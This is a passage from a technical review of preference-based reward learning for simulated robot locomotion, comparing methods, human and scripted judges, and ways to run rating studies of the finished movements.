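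Suppose a clip has three moments with rewards of 0, 0 and 3, and the second turn ends at the last moment. With equal weights, the clip scores 1, which gives it a 73% chance of being preferred to a clip that scores 0. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it scores 2.4 and its chance rises to 92%. The weights are used only while the reward model learns from comparisons. The policy trains on the reward $\hat r_t$ alone, which the network computes from the most recent stretch of movement.

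For the double backflip, Kim and colleagues followed PEBBLE's procedure. After the Hopper had explored for 10,000 steps, the researchers compared 100 pairs of clips, trained the reward model and relabelled the stored experience. They repeated this every 10,000 steps. Three rounds, or 300 comparisons, were enough for the Hopper to turn over twice in each jump. On that schedule, the last comparisons came after about 30,000 steps, or four minutes of simulated time. A Hopper trained with a reward that scored single moments failed to learn the movement.

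This is good evidence that the method can work, but not that a reward must count turns. Two years later, another group taught the Hopper a double backflip using three reward networks as small as those from 2017. If those networks also scored each moment separately, as seems likely, a reward for spinning fast while high off the ground may sometimes produce a second turn without counting turns. Kim and colleagues showed the flip on video but did not measure how often training succeeded, so the simpler reward could have failed partly through bad luck.

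They measured the benefit more carefully on standard tasks, where the policy learned from a fixed collection of stored movements and they made the comparisons themselves. The table gives average scores over eight runs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Stored movements | Reward for single moments | Preference Transformer | The task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
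| Hopper, from a partly trained policy | 12 | 85 | 83 |
| Hopper, half from an expert | 58 | 69 | 74 |
| Walker2d, from a partly trained policy | 72 | 71 | 73 |
| Walker2d, half from an expert | 108 | 110 | 108 |

The Preference Transformer helped the Hopper a great deal in one case but made almost no difference to the Walker. It also raised the average score of an Ant finding its way through a maze from 20 to 49. That result is less secure, because another group reported a serious bug in the maze tasks, and later researchers then left them out of their tests.

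The weights reflected events that a person would notice. In the maze, they rose sharply when the Ant turned towards the goal and when it flipped onto its back.

### Judging whole groups of clips

Even 300 comparisons are tedious to make one pair at a time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets the judge compare two groups of clips instead. The program arranges all the recent clips in a circular chart, with similar movements next to each other. Clicking the outer ring selects a family of movements, and clicking the inner ring selects a single clip. The judge assembles two groups, removes any clip that doesn't belong, and chooses the group that comes closer to the goal. Grey lines suggest comparisons on which the reward models disagree, but the judge can ignore them.

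The researchers used this interface to teach three movements for which no reward function existed:

- a double backflip for the Hopper, from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes
- the splits for the Walker, from 616 preferences in 40 minutes
- standing up and sitting for HalfCheetah, from 601 preferences in about 35 minutes

If one group has $m$ clips and the other has $n$, the program turns the judge's single decision into $\max(m,n)$ preferences, pairing the clips so that each appears at least once. For groups of eight and five clips, one click therefore produces eight preferences.

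All eight preferences come from one click, so if the judge misreads the groups, all eight may be wrong, whereas a mistake in an ordinary comparison affects only one. The judge also never considered the individual pairs, so if a group of good jumps contains one bad landing, the program may pair that landing with the best clip in the other group and record the wrong order. Because the same clips come up repeatedly, the eight preferences cover fewer distinct movements than eight ordinary comparisons would. Kompatscher and colleagues tried using all $m \times n$ pairs, which would give 40 here, but the resulting policies often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

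In a simulation, Kompatscher and colleagues had programs take the judge's place on six tasks, with five training runs for each method. When each method could make 400 comparisons, the interactive version earned 69% more reward on average than ordinary pairs. But its comparisons produced 690 preferences on average, against 400 for pairs. When the researchers gave every method the same number of preferences, the interactive version's lead was no longer statistically significant. A version that compared groups chosen automatically did significantly worse than ordinary pairs. Preferences from groups can be less useful than the same number of separate answers, unless somebody chooses the groups well. The simulated judge was unusually good at choosing them because it used the true reward to pick groups that ranged from bad to good.

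Ten people experienced in reinforcement learning also tried both interfaces, spending 21 minutes with each teaching the Hopper to move right. They produced 87% more preferences with groups, and 10.8% of these were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs, so shared mistakes didn't raise the overall error rate. Seven of the ten got a better policy from groups, and the average reward was 61% higher, though with so few people this could be chance. The participants found the group interface more useful but harder to use, and one described it as more mentally demanding.

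The time saved also depends on the movement. Including time spent exploring the chart, the double backflip took about 2 seconds per preference, but the splits took 3.9 and standing up took 3.5, which is no faster than the 3 to 5 seconds per answer in 2017. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 clips in a round because the chart becomes difficult to use with more.

### One video and 350 ratings

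A demonstration can replace some of the judgements. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (Gandhi, Oates and colleagues, 2019), a person watched a short piece of a demonstration video next to a clip of the Hopper, each about 0.3 seconds long, and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. A network learned to predict the rating from the video frames and the Hopper's observations and actions, and its prediction became the reward for TRPO.

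Judges may be more consistent when they rate similarity than when they give a plain score, because they can refer to the same video every time. The video also shows what the policy should do at each moment, much as a recorded motion does in tracking. But software doesn't have to convert the video into joint angles for the Hopper, because the judge decides what counts as similar.

Most early ratings were 1, since random flailing looks nothing like a backflip. A network trained on them can be right much of the time by always predicting 1, but the policy would then get the same reward for every movement. Gandhi and colleagues therefore trained on equal numbers of each rating and added a layer to the network. On test clips, it still predicted the exact rating only 42% of the time, but fewer than one prediction in ten was off by three points or more, which was accurate enough to train the policy.

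The main test used 350 ratings, 200 of them on random movements. The table compares the result with a policy trained from 350 ordinary comparisons and with one trained directly on the hand-written backflip formula, which also supplied the scores.

| Training | Backflips in 8 seconds | Score under the written formula |
|---|---|---|
| 350 comparisons | 1 | 2,064 |
| One video and 350 ratings | 2 | 3,365 |
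| The written formula itself | 2 | 19,860 |

The ratings did better than the comparisons, but the two methods didn't start with the same information. The demonstration video came from the policy in the last row, which was already trained on the written formula. A designer with such a policy wouldn't need another method to teach the flip.

A second test is closer to how someone might use the method. Gandhi and colleagues took a six-second YouTube video of a person doing a backflip, collected 365 ratings, and trained the Hopper to flip. The Hopper has one leg and no arms, so the judge had to decide which of its poses corresponded to the person's, which is fairly easy for people but difficult for software. The test had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the video helped.

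The backflip ratings also helped the Hopper learn to hop. With 55 new ratings, it scored 767 when trained using a network that had already learned to judge backflips, compared with 433 using a new network.

### Changing what the reward model learns

The methods so far all give the policy a reward at each step. But people compare whole clips, and many different sets of step rewards can fit the same judgement. If a three-step clip should score 6 in total, its steps could score 2, 2 and 2, or 6, 0 and 0, or 10, −2 and −2. Comparisons alone don't distinguish between these, but each would train the policy differently.

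Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, avoid the problem by never using the values of single steps to train the policy. Their model learns the advantage of each action from comparisons and adds up the advantages over a clip. The policy then learns to copy the actions in stored clips, giving more weight to clips with a higher total:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{\tau} \exp\!\Big(\frac{A(\tau)}{\lambda}\Big) \sum_{t \in \tau} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

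Here $A(\tau)$ is the total advantage of clip $\tau$, and $\lambda$ controls how selective the copying is. A clip with a total advantage of 2 counts 2.7 times as much as a clip with a total of 1 when $\lambda$ is 1, and 7.4 times as much when $\lambda$ is 0.5. The program sets $\lambda$ so that a chosen share of the clips has a real influence on the policy.

Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS on the Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and on ten tasks for a robot arm. On the arm tasks, with 500 comparisons, weighting whole clips led to success 78% of the time, compared with 63% to 67% for weighting single steps. On the four walking and running bodies, the better of the two versions of PAWS beat every other method, sometimes narrowly. The Hopper scored 637 with 500 comparisons, against 571 for the best alternative. With 50 comparisons, one version did worse on HalfCheetah than copying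 all the stored movements (810 against 1,019).

For those four bodies, an already trained policy supplied the answers. People judged only two of the arm tasks. Ten people made 50 comparisons on each, and PAWS came first on both. The method also gives every moment in a clip the same weight, so a clip with an excellent take-off and a bad landing would count for or against both. In these tests the policy learned only from stored movements, so it could learn a backflip only if they already included one.

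*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) introduced SARA, a method that learns a reward without predicting the outcomes of comparisons. SARA puts all the preferred clips in one set and all the others in a second set, and discards the pairings. A network learns to summarise each set as a list of numbers, making the two lists as different as possible. The reward is the cosine similarity between the list for the latest movement and the list for the preferred set. It is 1 when these lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

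SARA is meant to make mistaken answers less harmful. In the usual method, a wrong answer pushes the reward the wrong way for that pair. In SARA, a bad clip that ends up in the preferred set has little in common with the rest of the set, so it has little influence on the summary.

Rajaram and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the human answers in existing collections of 100 to 500 comparisons. On one set of Hopper movements, reversing 20% of the answers lowered SARA's score from 85 to 83 and the Preference Transformer's from 74 to 50. Reversing 40% lowered SARA's score to 66. Some of the variation is clearly chance, since the Preference Transformer did better with 10% of the answers reversed than with none. Across six sets of tasks and four error rates, SARA beat the Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 cases. But the Preference Transformer scored higher on the Hopper (90 against 80)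 when the answers were correct and the stored movements included many by an expert.

Rajaram and colleagues used a fixed collection of answers and worked with the Hopper, the Walker2d, a robot arm in a kitchen and a robot hand. None of the tasks was acrobatic. A backflip would be harder for this method because the judge's standard rises during training. A quarter turn that wins an early comparison stays in the preferred set even after the Hopper has learned to do better.

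The sets could also help with conflicting aims. Kim and colleagues told their Hopper judges to favour distance and low energy use, but to mark down a robot that landed unsteadily even if it had gone further. Each answer combines these aims, and the reward model learns one fixed compromise between them. Anyone who later wants a gentler landing has to collect new comparisons. Rajaram and colleagues suggest sorting clips into more than two sets, such as preferred and fast, preferred and slow, and not preferred. They have not tested this, partly because no suitable collection of judgements exists.

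### The human effort behind each movement

The table lists the movements that researchers have taught without a benchmark reward, along with the judgements each one took.

| Movement | Method | Judgements | Human time | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, repeated backflips | Christiano and colleagues, pairs | 900 comparisons | under 1 hour | the researchers |
| HalfCheetah, moving on one leg | Christiano and colleagues, pairs | 800 comparisons | under 1 hour | the researchers |
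| Hopper, backflip | Gandhi and colleagues, video of another Hopper | 350 ratings | not reported | not reported |
| Hopper, backflip | Gandhi and colleagues, YouTube video | 365 ratings | not reported | not reported |
| Hopper, backflip | Liu and colleagues, learned dynamics | not reported | none | a script |
| Hopper, double backflip | Kim and colleagues, Preference Transformer | 300 comparisons | not reported | the researchers |
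| Hopper, double backflip | Kompatscher and colleagues, groups | 1,032 preferences | 34 minutes | the researchers |
| Walker, splits | Kompatscher and colleagues, groups | 616 preferences | 40 minutes | the researchers |
| HalfCheetah, standing up and sitting | Kompatscher and colleagues, groups | 601 preferences | about 35 minutes | the researchers |

The numbers of judgements measure different things. A comparison is one decision about two clips, a rating is one decision about a clip and a piece of video, and a preference from groups is only part of a decision. The Preference Transformer's 300 comparisons may have taken more or less time than the 1,032 preferences from groups for a double backflip, so the counts don't show that it needs less than a third of the work.

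Kim and colleagues' labelling times for their other tasks don't settle this. They report that 500 Hopper comparisons took at most 10 minutes, or 1.2 seconds for each pair of three-second clips, and that 100 others took one to two hours. The two times may have been swapped.

Clip length also differs, from 1.5 seconds in 2017 to 0.3 seconds in the video method. The standard of success ranges from a single flip to a flip that the Hopper can repeat indefinitely. None of the rows includes a success rate over repeated training runs. Where the judges are known, they were either a script or people who had built the method.

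## Judgements from people, scripts and vision-language models

A scripted teacher answers comparisons instantly and by the same rule every time, which makes it easy to test many methods under equal conditions. But its answers come from a reward function, so it can only judge movements that already have one. People can judge movements that have no reward function, and researchers have recently begun to use language models for this too, though scripts, people and models each make different mistakes.

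### Scripts with built-in errors

The scripted teacher in the 2017 tests always picked the clip with the higher total reward. *B-Pref* considered this unrealistic and added five imperfections, testing them one at a time.

| Teacher | Behaviour | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | sometimes picks the worse clip, mostly when the totals are close | $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistaken | reverses its answer at random | 10% of answers |
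| Short-sighted | gives more weight to the end of the clip | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Skipping | gives no answer if both totals are low | a threshold |
| Equal | declares a tie if the totals are close | a threshold |

The stochastic and short-sighted teachers both come from one formula for the probability of preferring clip 1:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^2_t\big)}$$

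Here $H$ is the number of steps in a clip, $r_t$ is the true reward, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. With $\beta = 0$ the answers are random, and as $\beta$ grows they become perfect. If $\beta$ is 1 and nothing is discounted, the teacher picks the worse clip 47.5% of the time when the clips' total rewards differ by 0.1, but only 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5. The mistaken teacher is wrong 10% of the time however obvious the answer is. That is twice the error rate that Christiano and colleagues allowed for, since half of the random answers they assumed would be right by chance.

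With a $\gamma$ of 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight, so the teacher would judge a backflip largely by its landing.

*B-Pref* tested PEBBLE and a PPO version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE did better on most of them, but both methods often did badly with the mistaken and stochastic teachers. Results from a perfect script can therefore make a method look more dependable than it would be with people.

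Skipped and tied answers did much less harm. In training a four-legged body to walk, they even worked better than perfect answers. This is likely because a perfect script always picks a winner, even between two nearly identical clips, which trains the reward model to separate clips that hardly differ.

Later researchers adopted the same set of errors. *RIME* (2024), for example, defines its scripted teachers in the same way. But all these teachers start from the correct reward and add errors to its judgements. None of them can represent a person's dislike of a gait that the reward rates highly, though catching such gaits is often the reason to use a human judge.

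### How often people test the methods

Fewer than half of the algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 for learning from preferences were tested with people other than their authors, according to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026). That paper credits the count to *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024), which argues that tests with real people are essential because other researchers have found that algorithms can perform differently with simulated answers than with human ones.

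Some judgements need neither a person nor a script. Muslimani and Taylor recorded 50,000 steps of random movement and labelled every step with the lowest possible reward. They trained the reward model on these labels before asking for any judgements, so nobody had to spend time marking down random movement. They added this initial training to four existing methods and tested them on nine tasks, with a scripted teacher providing the later judgements. It significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and never made it significantly worse. They also tried it with 16 people.

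The labels would be less reliable for a backflip. A random fall may contain a moment of fast backward rotation, and the reward model would at first assign it no value.

### Crowdworkers and written criteria

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected judgements on a much larger scale. They paid about 100 people, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics, to compare clips from 30 tasks. For each set of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah movements, the workers compared 2,000 pairs of four-second clips. They received written criteria and five worked examples. The researchers discarded labels from workers who did poorly on pairs that experts had already judged.

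With the examples and the filter, the workers agreed with experts 98% of the time on a driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. This figure is hard to generalise to body movement. The driving criteria had a strict order, with reaching the finish first, then avoiding a collision, then speed. For Hopper, workers had to recognise an "unstable center of gravity", which leaves more room for disagreement. The filter also raises the figure by removing the least accurate labels.

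For the moving bodies, Yuan and colleagues trained some reward models on the crowd's answers and others on a script's, then used them to train policies on stored movements with three standard algorithms. The table gives the policies' average scores over nine sets of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah movements, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The "simple" reward models score each moment separately, while the transformers also use what came before.

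| Algorithm | Task's own reward | Script, simple | Crowd, simple | Script, transformer | Crowd, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 82 | 74 | 73 | 70 | 69 |
| CQL | 78 | 51 | 50 | 52 | 56 |
| TD3BC | 76 | 75 | 52 | 63 | 72 |

With IQL, the crowd's answers and the script's led to almost the same scores. That is a good result for the crowd, because the scores were calculated from the same reward that the script used to answer. With TD3BC, the crowd's answers led to much lower scores than the script's with the simple model, but higher scores with the transformer. Each result averages only three training runs, and results on individual tasks varied even more. On one set of Hopper movements, the same crowd answers led to a score of 87 with the simple model and 23 with the transformer. A single comparison between people and scripts can therefore depend more on the training method than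 on the judges.

With 100 crowd comparisons on that Hopper set, choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed gave a score of 63, against 43 for random pairs. In the 2017 tests, where a script judged the pairs, random pairs had sometimes worked better.

A single choice between two clips doesn't show what the judge liked about the winner. Yuan and colleagues therefore also asked workers to compare clips of a two-legged walker on five separate attributes:

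- **Speed:** how quickly it moves to the right.
- **Stride:** the greatest distance between its feet.
- **Leg preference:** whether the left leg leads and drags the right, or the reverse.
- **Torso height:** the average height of the torso during the movement.
- **Humanness:** how closely the movement resembles a person's.

A network learns to rate how strongly each clip shows each attribute, from 0 to 1. A user can then ask for a long stride or a high torso, and the reward favours movements close to the requested values. The attributes are not fully separate. Workers were also told to mark a clip down on stride if the walker fell or shook, so a policy trained for a longer stride is partly trained for balance.

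Humanness is the hardest of the five to express as a formula. To check it, Yuan and colleagues trained a policy to move at three levels of humanness, 0.1, 0.6 and 1, and showed the clips to five people without revealing the levels. All five correctly identified the most human clip, and four correctly identified the least human. If they had been guessing, the chance of all five identifying the most human clip would have been 1 in 243. But the levels were far apart, so the test doesn't show whether people would agree about two reasonably natural gaits.

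The same system taught the walker to do several front flips in a row from 200 human comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. People answered during training, and the program updated the reward model after every 50 answers. Yuan and colleagues showed two successful examples but gave no success rate.

### Rating one clip at a time

If both clips in a comparison are bad, the judge can call a tie, but the program stores the same answer as it would for two excellent clips. With ratings, a person grades one clip at a time, so two bad clips both get low grades.

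Christiano and colleagues had found in 2017 that a reward model trained to predict exact scores did worse than one trained on comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues avoid part of that problem by using only the order of the ratings. Their method, R4, takes one clip from each rating class, adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and ranks the totals. The loss is the average squared difference between the ranks and the ratings:

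$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\text{rank}_i - \text{rating}_i\big)^2$$

Suppose a person rates three clips 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. It falls to zero once the model ranks the clips in the same order as the person, whatever the gaps between their totals. An ordinary ranking changes in sudden jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training, so R4 uses a smooth approximation.

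An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), divides the scale of possible returns into fixed bands and pushes the predicted returns of all clips with the same rating towards the middle of one band. If a person gives the top rating to two flips, one slightly better than the other, RbRL tends to predict similar returns for both, while R4 allows the reward model to score the better one higher. R4 also tolerates some inconsistency in the ratings, because its loss favours the right order as long as better clips get higher ratings on average.

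Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 with eight people, six of whom rated clips of the Hopper. The clips lasted up to 200 steps, because 50 steps were too few to judge the movement and much longer clips are harder to learn from. The raters chose their own scales and could extend them if they saw something worse than their lowest grade. They used between 4 and 12 grades, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar rewards from the environment.

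When each person gave 100 ratings, the Hopper reached an average score of 1,410 using R4 and 724 using RbRL. R4 also did better on a task where a robot arm reaches for a target. Raters' answers to a workload questionnaire averaged about 2 out of 7, so they didn't find the work demanding.

The Hopper's score of 1,410 is far below the task's threshold of 3,800, and a Hopper that stood still for a whole episode would already get about 1,000. Clips were also shorter when the Hopper fell early, so a reward model could rank many of them correctly by giving the same positive reward at every step, which would give longer clips higher totals.

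The human test also didn't measure ratings against comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues did that only with simulated answers, and R4 ended with a significantly higher score than PEBBLE, SURF and two other methods on four of six tasks. They allowed the same number of ratings as comparisons, although a comparison requires the judge to watch two clips and a rating only one. The results suggest that ratings can save viewing time if people rate as consistently as a script.

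### What a choice between clips means

Most of these methods assume that a judge adds up the good and bad moments in a clip and ignores what happens before and after it. Knox, Stone and others proposed a different model in 2022, in which people compare what the body did with the best it could have done. The shortfall is the clip's regret. Leaving out discounting and randomness, it is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^{*}(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^{*}(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

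where $V^{*}(s)$ is the highest return that any policy could achieve from state $s$. The judge tends to prefer the clip with less regret.

The two models can predict opposite preferences. Suppose the first clip starts with a Hopper moving at full speed. It could earn 100 points from there, but it earns 10 and then trips, after which it can earn at most 5 more. Its regret is 100 − (10 + 5) = 85. The second clip starts with a Hopper standing still, from where it could earn 90 points. It crouches and pushes off well, earning 3 points, and can still earn the other 87, so its regret is zero. A judge who adds up rewards prefers the first clip by 10 to 3, while one who goes by regret prefers the second.

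This matters for a backflip because a good crouch earns nothing by itself. Under the regret model, a judge can reward it immediately.

When Knox and others had people compare short routes in a simple grid game, regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did. A person can work out the best route on a small grid, but nobody knows the best a Hopper could do from a given pose. A judge of robot clips can therefore have only a rough expectation of what was possible.

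Even if people do go by regret, the usual method may still lead to the right policy. Minus the regret is the sum, over the steps of the clip, of

$$r_t + V^{*}(s_{t+1}) - V^{*}(s_t)$$

This is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^{*}$ as the potential. A reward model that treats the answers as sums of rewards would therefore learn a shaped version of the true reward, which has the same best policies. This holds only if the model learns the shaped reward accurately, including its zero point if falling can end an episode.

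Written instructions can push judges towards the summed-reward model or the regret model. The 2017 contractors had to count only events they saw, which favours summed reward. Yuan and colleagues told their workers to mark down a Hopper that was about to fall, even though the clip might end before the fall. That instruction is closer to regret, but the simple reward model in their tests was still based on the assumption that workers had added up the rewards.

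### When people want different movements

Suppose half the judges want the Hopper to take long bounds and the other half want short, quick hops. A reward model trained on their pooled answers does best by predicting a 50% chance that a judge prefers one gait over the other, so it gives both the same total reward. Training may then produce either gait, or an awkward mixture that neither group wanted.

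When judges split unevenly, the trained policy follows only the majority's preference. If 60% prefer long bounds, the reward model scores long bounds higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Training pushes the policy towards the highest reward however small the difference is, so the Hopper would always take long bounds and 40% of the judges would never see the gait they prefer.

Training a separate policy for each person avoids this problem, but few people will provide enough answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, introduced a compromise called PREC, which sorts people into a few groups and trains one reward model and one policy for each. It first trains a shared network to predict how the body will move next, using everyone's clips but none of their judgements. It then repeats two steps:

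1. Assign each person to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's answers.
2. Retrain each group's reward model on its members' answers, giving a small weight to everyone else's.

The small weight matters when a group has only a few members, because its reward model would otherwise memorise their answers, including the mistakes.

In the main test, 30 scripted users each labelled 50 Hopper clips as good or bad. The scripts gave different weights to low energy use, steady posture and a regular gait. Kim, Lee and colleagues measured how well each user's assigned policy suited that user's weights. With three or five groups, PREC generally did better than both a single pooled policy and a separate policy for each user, on average and for the least satisfied 30% of users. The advantage largely remained when they altered 16% or 28% of the labels using the error types from *B-Pref*.

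Scripts are easier to group than people because each script had fixed weights for the same three qualities. A person might care about a quality outside those three, or change their mind after seeing more clips. The deployer also has to choose the number of groups, and a person with unusual tastes may still end up in a group that doesn't suit them.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate reward model for each teacher and trains a set of policies that balance the teachers' preferences in different ways. Users can then see how the policies behave before choosing the trade-off that suits them, but each extra teacher requires a separate set of answers.

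### Labels from language and vision-language models

A vision-language model can compare attempts at a movement that has no reward formula, and it is available at any time. RL-VLM-F (2024) gives the model a written goal and images from two moments of behaviour, then prompts it to choose the image closer to the goal. These choices train a reward model much as human comparisons do.

Images work reasonably well for judging tasks such as folding a cloth, where the goal is a visible end state. They work poorly for judging movement, because a still picture of an upside-down Hopper could come from a front flip or a backflip.

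Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, raise the same concern about legged robots. They say an earlier system, DAPPER, uses a vision-language model to encourage stable walking and chooses its questions carefully to limit the cost. In their view, labels from such models are still expensive and miss details such as whether a robot is moving at exactly the commanded speed.

MAPL gives a language model numbers instead of pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini receives measurements from evenly spaced moments in two attempts by a simulated four-legged robot. It ranks the attempts separately on stability, smoothness and how well they match the commanded speed. MAPL queries the model several times and takes the majority answer. It then trains a scoring function for each quality and combines the scores using weights chosen by a person.

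Repeating each query removes some random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. It also multiplies the number of queries, which Chen and colleagues limit by updating the reward model only once for every 100 policy updates.

On flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, policies trained on these labels matched the commanded speed about as well as, or better than, policies trained on an expert's reward. Chen and colleagues conclude that MAPL removes the need to design a reward for each task. This slightly overstates the result, because they used a smoothness weight of 0.1 for flat ground and hills but 0.25 for stairs and obstacles. The written criteria also include much of what an expert would put into a formula, such as keeping the base at a given height and limiting how fast the body rolls and pitches.

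The main measure was the robot's speed, so the result doesn't show how often people would agree with the model's rankings. For these three qualities, a short script could compute most of the answers from the same numbers. A language model would be more useful for a movement that is easier to describe than to measure, but its labels for that movement would also be harder to check without asking people.

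## Having people rate the finished movement

When training ends, somebody has to check whether the policy does what the designer wanted. In 2017, OpenAI's researchers compared their two backflips by watching both and picking the one they preferred. A fairer comparison needs clips from several training runs and raters who don't know which reward produced which clip. The raters also need to judge separately whether the Hopper did a backflip and whether it did it well.

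### What the return leaves open

The return grades a policy by a reward function, so it ignores whatever the reward function ignores. Tirinzoni and colleagues wrote a deliberately vague reward for running that pays 1 point for every step on which

$$v_x^2 + v_y^2 > 2$$

where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the two horizontal components of the humanoid's velocity. Any movement faster than about 1.4 metres per second earns the maximum. A humanoid that runs forwards and one that scrambles sideways on all fours can therefore have identical returns. Policies trained from scratch on rewards like this one moved in completely unnatural ways.

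A simulated body's return may not reflect how well it moved. DeepMimic's humanoid earned almost as much for a small backward hop as for a real backflip, while two of Gandhi and colleagues' Hoppers flipped equally often but earned very different scores. Merk, Geles and colleagues found in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* that hand-made rewards for drone aerobatics agreed with human judgement only 60.7% of the time.

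A single rating of how good a movement is combines two judgements. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* separates them into completion, which is how fully the behaviour achieves the task, and naturalness, which is how closely it matches the rater's expectations of how to do the task. Suppose one Hopper turns over cleanly but lands on its back, while another thrashes its way round and lands on its foot. A rater giving a single score has to weigh the landing against the clean turn, and different raters will weigh them differently. With two questions, the first Hopper gets a low mark for completion and the second a low mark for naturalness, so the designer knows what to fix in each.

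### Setting up a rating study

The task needs a written description before anyone sees the clips, and every rater should read the same one. "Does a backflip" leaves it unclear whether the landing counts. "The robot jumps, turns backwards through a full circle in the air, and lands on its foot without falling" is clearer. Task descriptions are easy to get wrong, and BIRD's developers found inaccurate ones in their own study.

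Luck affects every training run, so the study needs several runs of each method, with different random seeds, and clips from all of them. Showing only the best run reveals what a method can do, but not how it usually performs. If the aim is to find out whether a score tracks human judgement, the clips should also cover low, middling and high scores. But a sample chosen by score no longer shows how often a method succeeds, because measuring that requires clips drawn at random.

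The raters must not be able to tell which method produced a clip. Every method's videos should have the same camera angle, length and floor colour, because an observant rater will soon recognise a method by such differences even if its name is hidden. The clips should also appear in random order. Raters often become stricter or more lenient as they go along, and a random order spreads that change evenly over the methods. When the clips appear in pairs, the program should choose at random which one goes on the left, in case undecided raters favour one side.

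Comparing clips in pairs is good for detecting small differences, since people compare two clips more consistently than they score one. But a rater can prefer one clip even when both are terrible. A five-point scale would reveal that, and it produces numbers that researchers can compare with a benchmark score. Letting raters also answer "both" or "neither" is a compromise that keeps the simplicity of pairs.

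Showing some clips twice, without telling the raters, measures how consistent each rater is. The two raters in BIRD's study gave the same completion score the second time for 84% of the repeated clips and the same naturalness score for 62%. If raters often change their own scores, some of the disagreement between them may come from indecision rather than different tastes.

For OpenAI's two backflips, five training runs with each reward would give 25 pairs, each matching a run from one reward with a run from the other. Thirty people could each judge ten pairs in a few minutes, which would give 12 answers per pair.

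### What 50 ratings can show

Suppose 50 people each watch one pair of clips, and 34 of them prefer policy A. The share is 68%, but another 50 people would probably give a somewhat different number. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of independent ratings, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.68$ and $n = 50$, the interval is 0.667 ± 0.125, or about 54% to 79%. The whole interval lies above 50%, so there is fairly good evidence that most people like these raters would prefer A, though the majority could be narrow or large.

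The calculation assumes that each rating is independent evidence of what people prefer. Fifty ratings from one person aren't independent, because if that person dislikes bent knees, the dislike affects all 50 answers. Other people may not share that dislike, so the 50 answers would show how reliably one person prefers A, but almost nothing about how many people do.

Studies often fall between these extremes, with several people each giving several ratings. A common approximation for the effective number of ratings is

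$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of ratings per person and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different people) to 1 (identical). If five people give ten ratings each and $\rho$ is 0.3, the 50 ratings are worth only about 13.5 independent ones. The interval around 68% then runs from about 42% to 86%, so it no longer shows that most people prefer A. With a single rater, there is no way even to estimate $\rho$.

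The clips raise the same problem. If 50 people all watch one video of each policy, their ratings are good evidence about those two videos, but the next training run might look quite different. Clips from the same task also tend to resemble each other, because they share a body, a goal and often a training run. It is safer to treat the task as the unit of analysis. One method, the bootstrap, randomly draws as many tasks as the study had, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result from them. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. If there is only one task, such as the backflip, the researcher can resample training runs instead.

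### Humanoids trained with and without human motion

Tirinzoni and colleagues had raters compare Meta Motivo, which they had trained partly to resemble recorded human motion, with policies trained only to maximise a reward. The comparison covered 45 reward functions and 50 target poses. For each function or pose, they trained three policies with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and kept the one that scored best.

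Fifty raters saw each pair of videos, with the sides randomised and the source hidden. They judged separately whether each humanoid had achieved its goal. The form described the reward tasks in words and showed the target poses as pictures. The raters also chose the more human-like movement and could answer "both" or "neither".

On the reward tasks, the raters found Meta Motivo and TD3 about equally successful, although Meta Motivo's standard version earned only 61% as much return as TD3. TD3's additional return evidently came from differences that the raters either couldn't see or didn't consider part of the task. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 more human-like in 4%.

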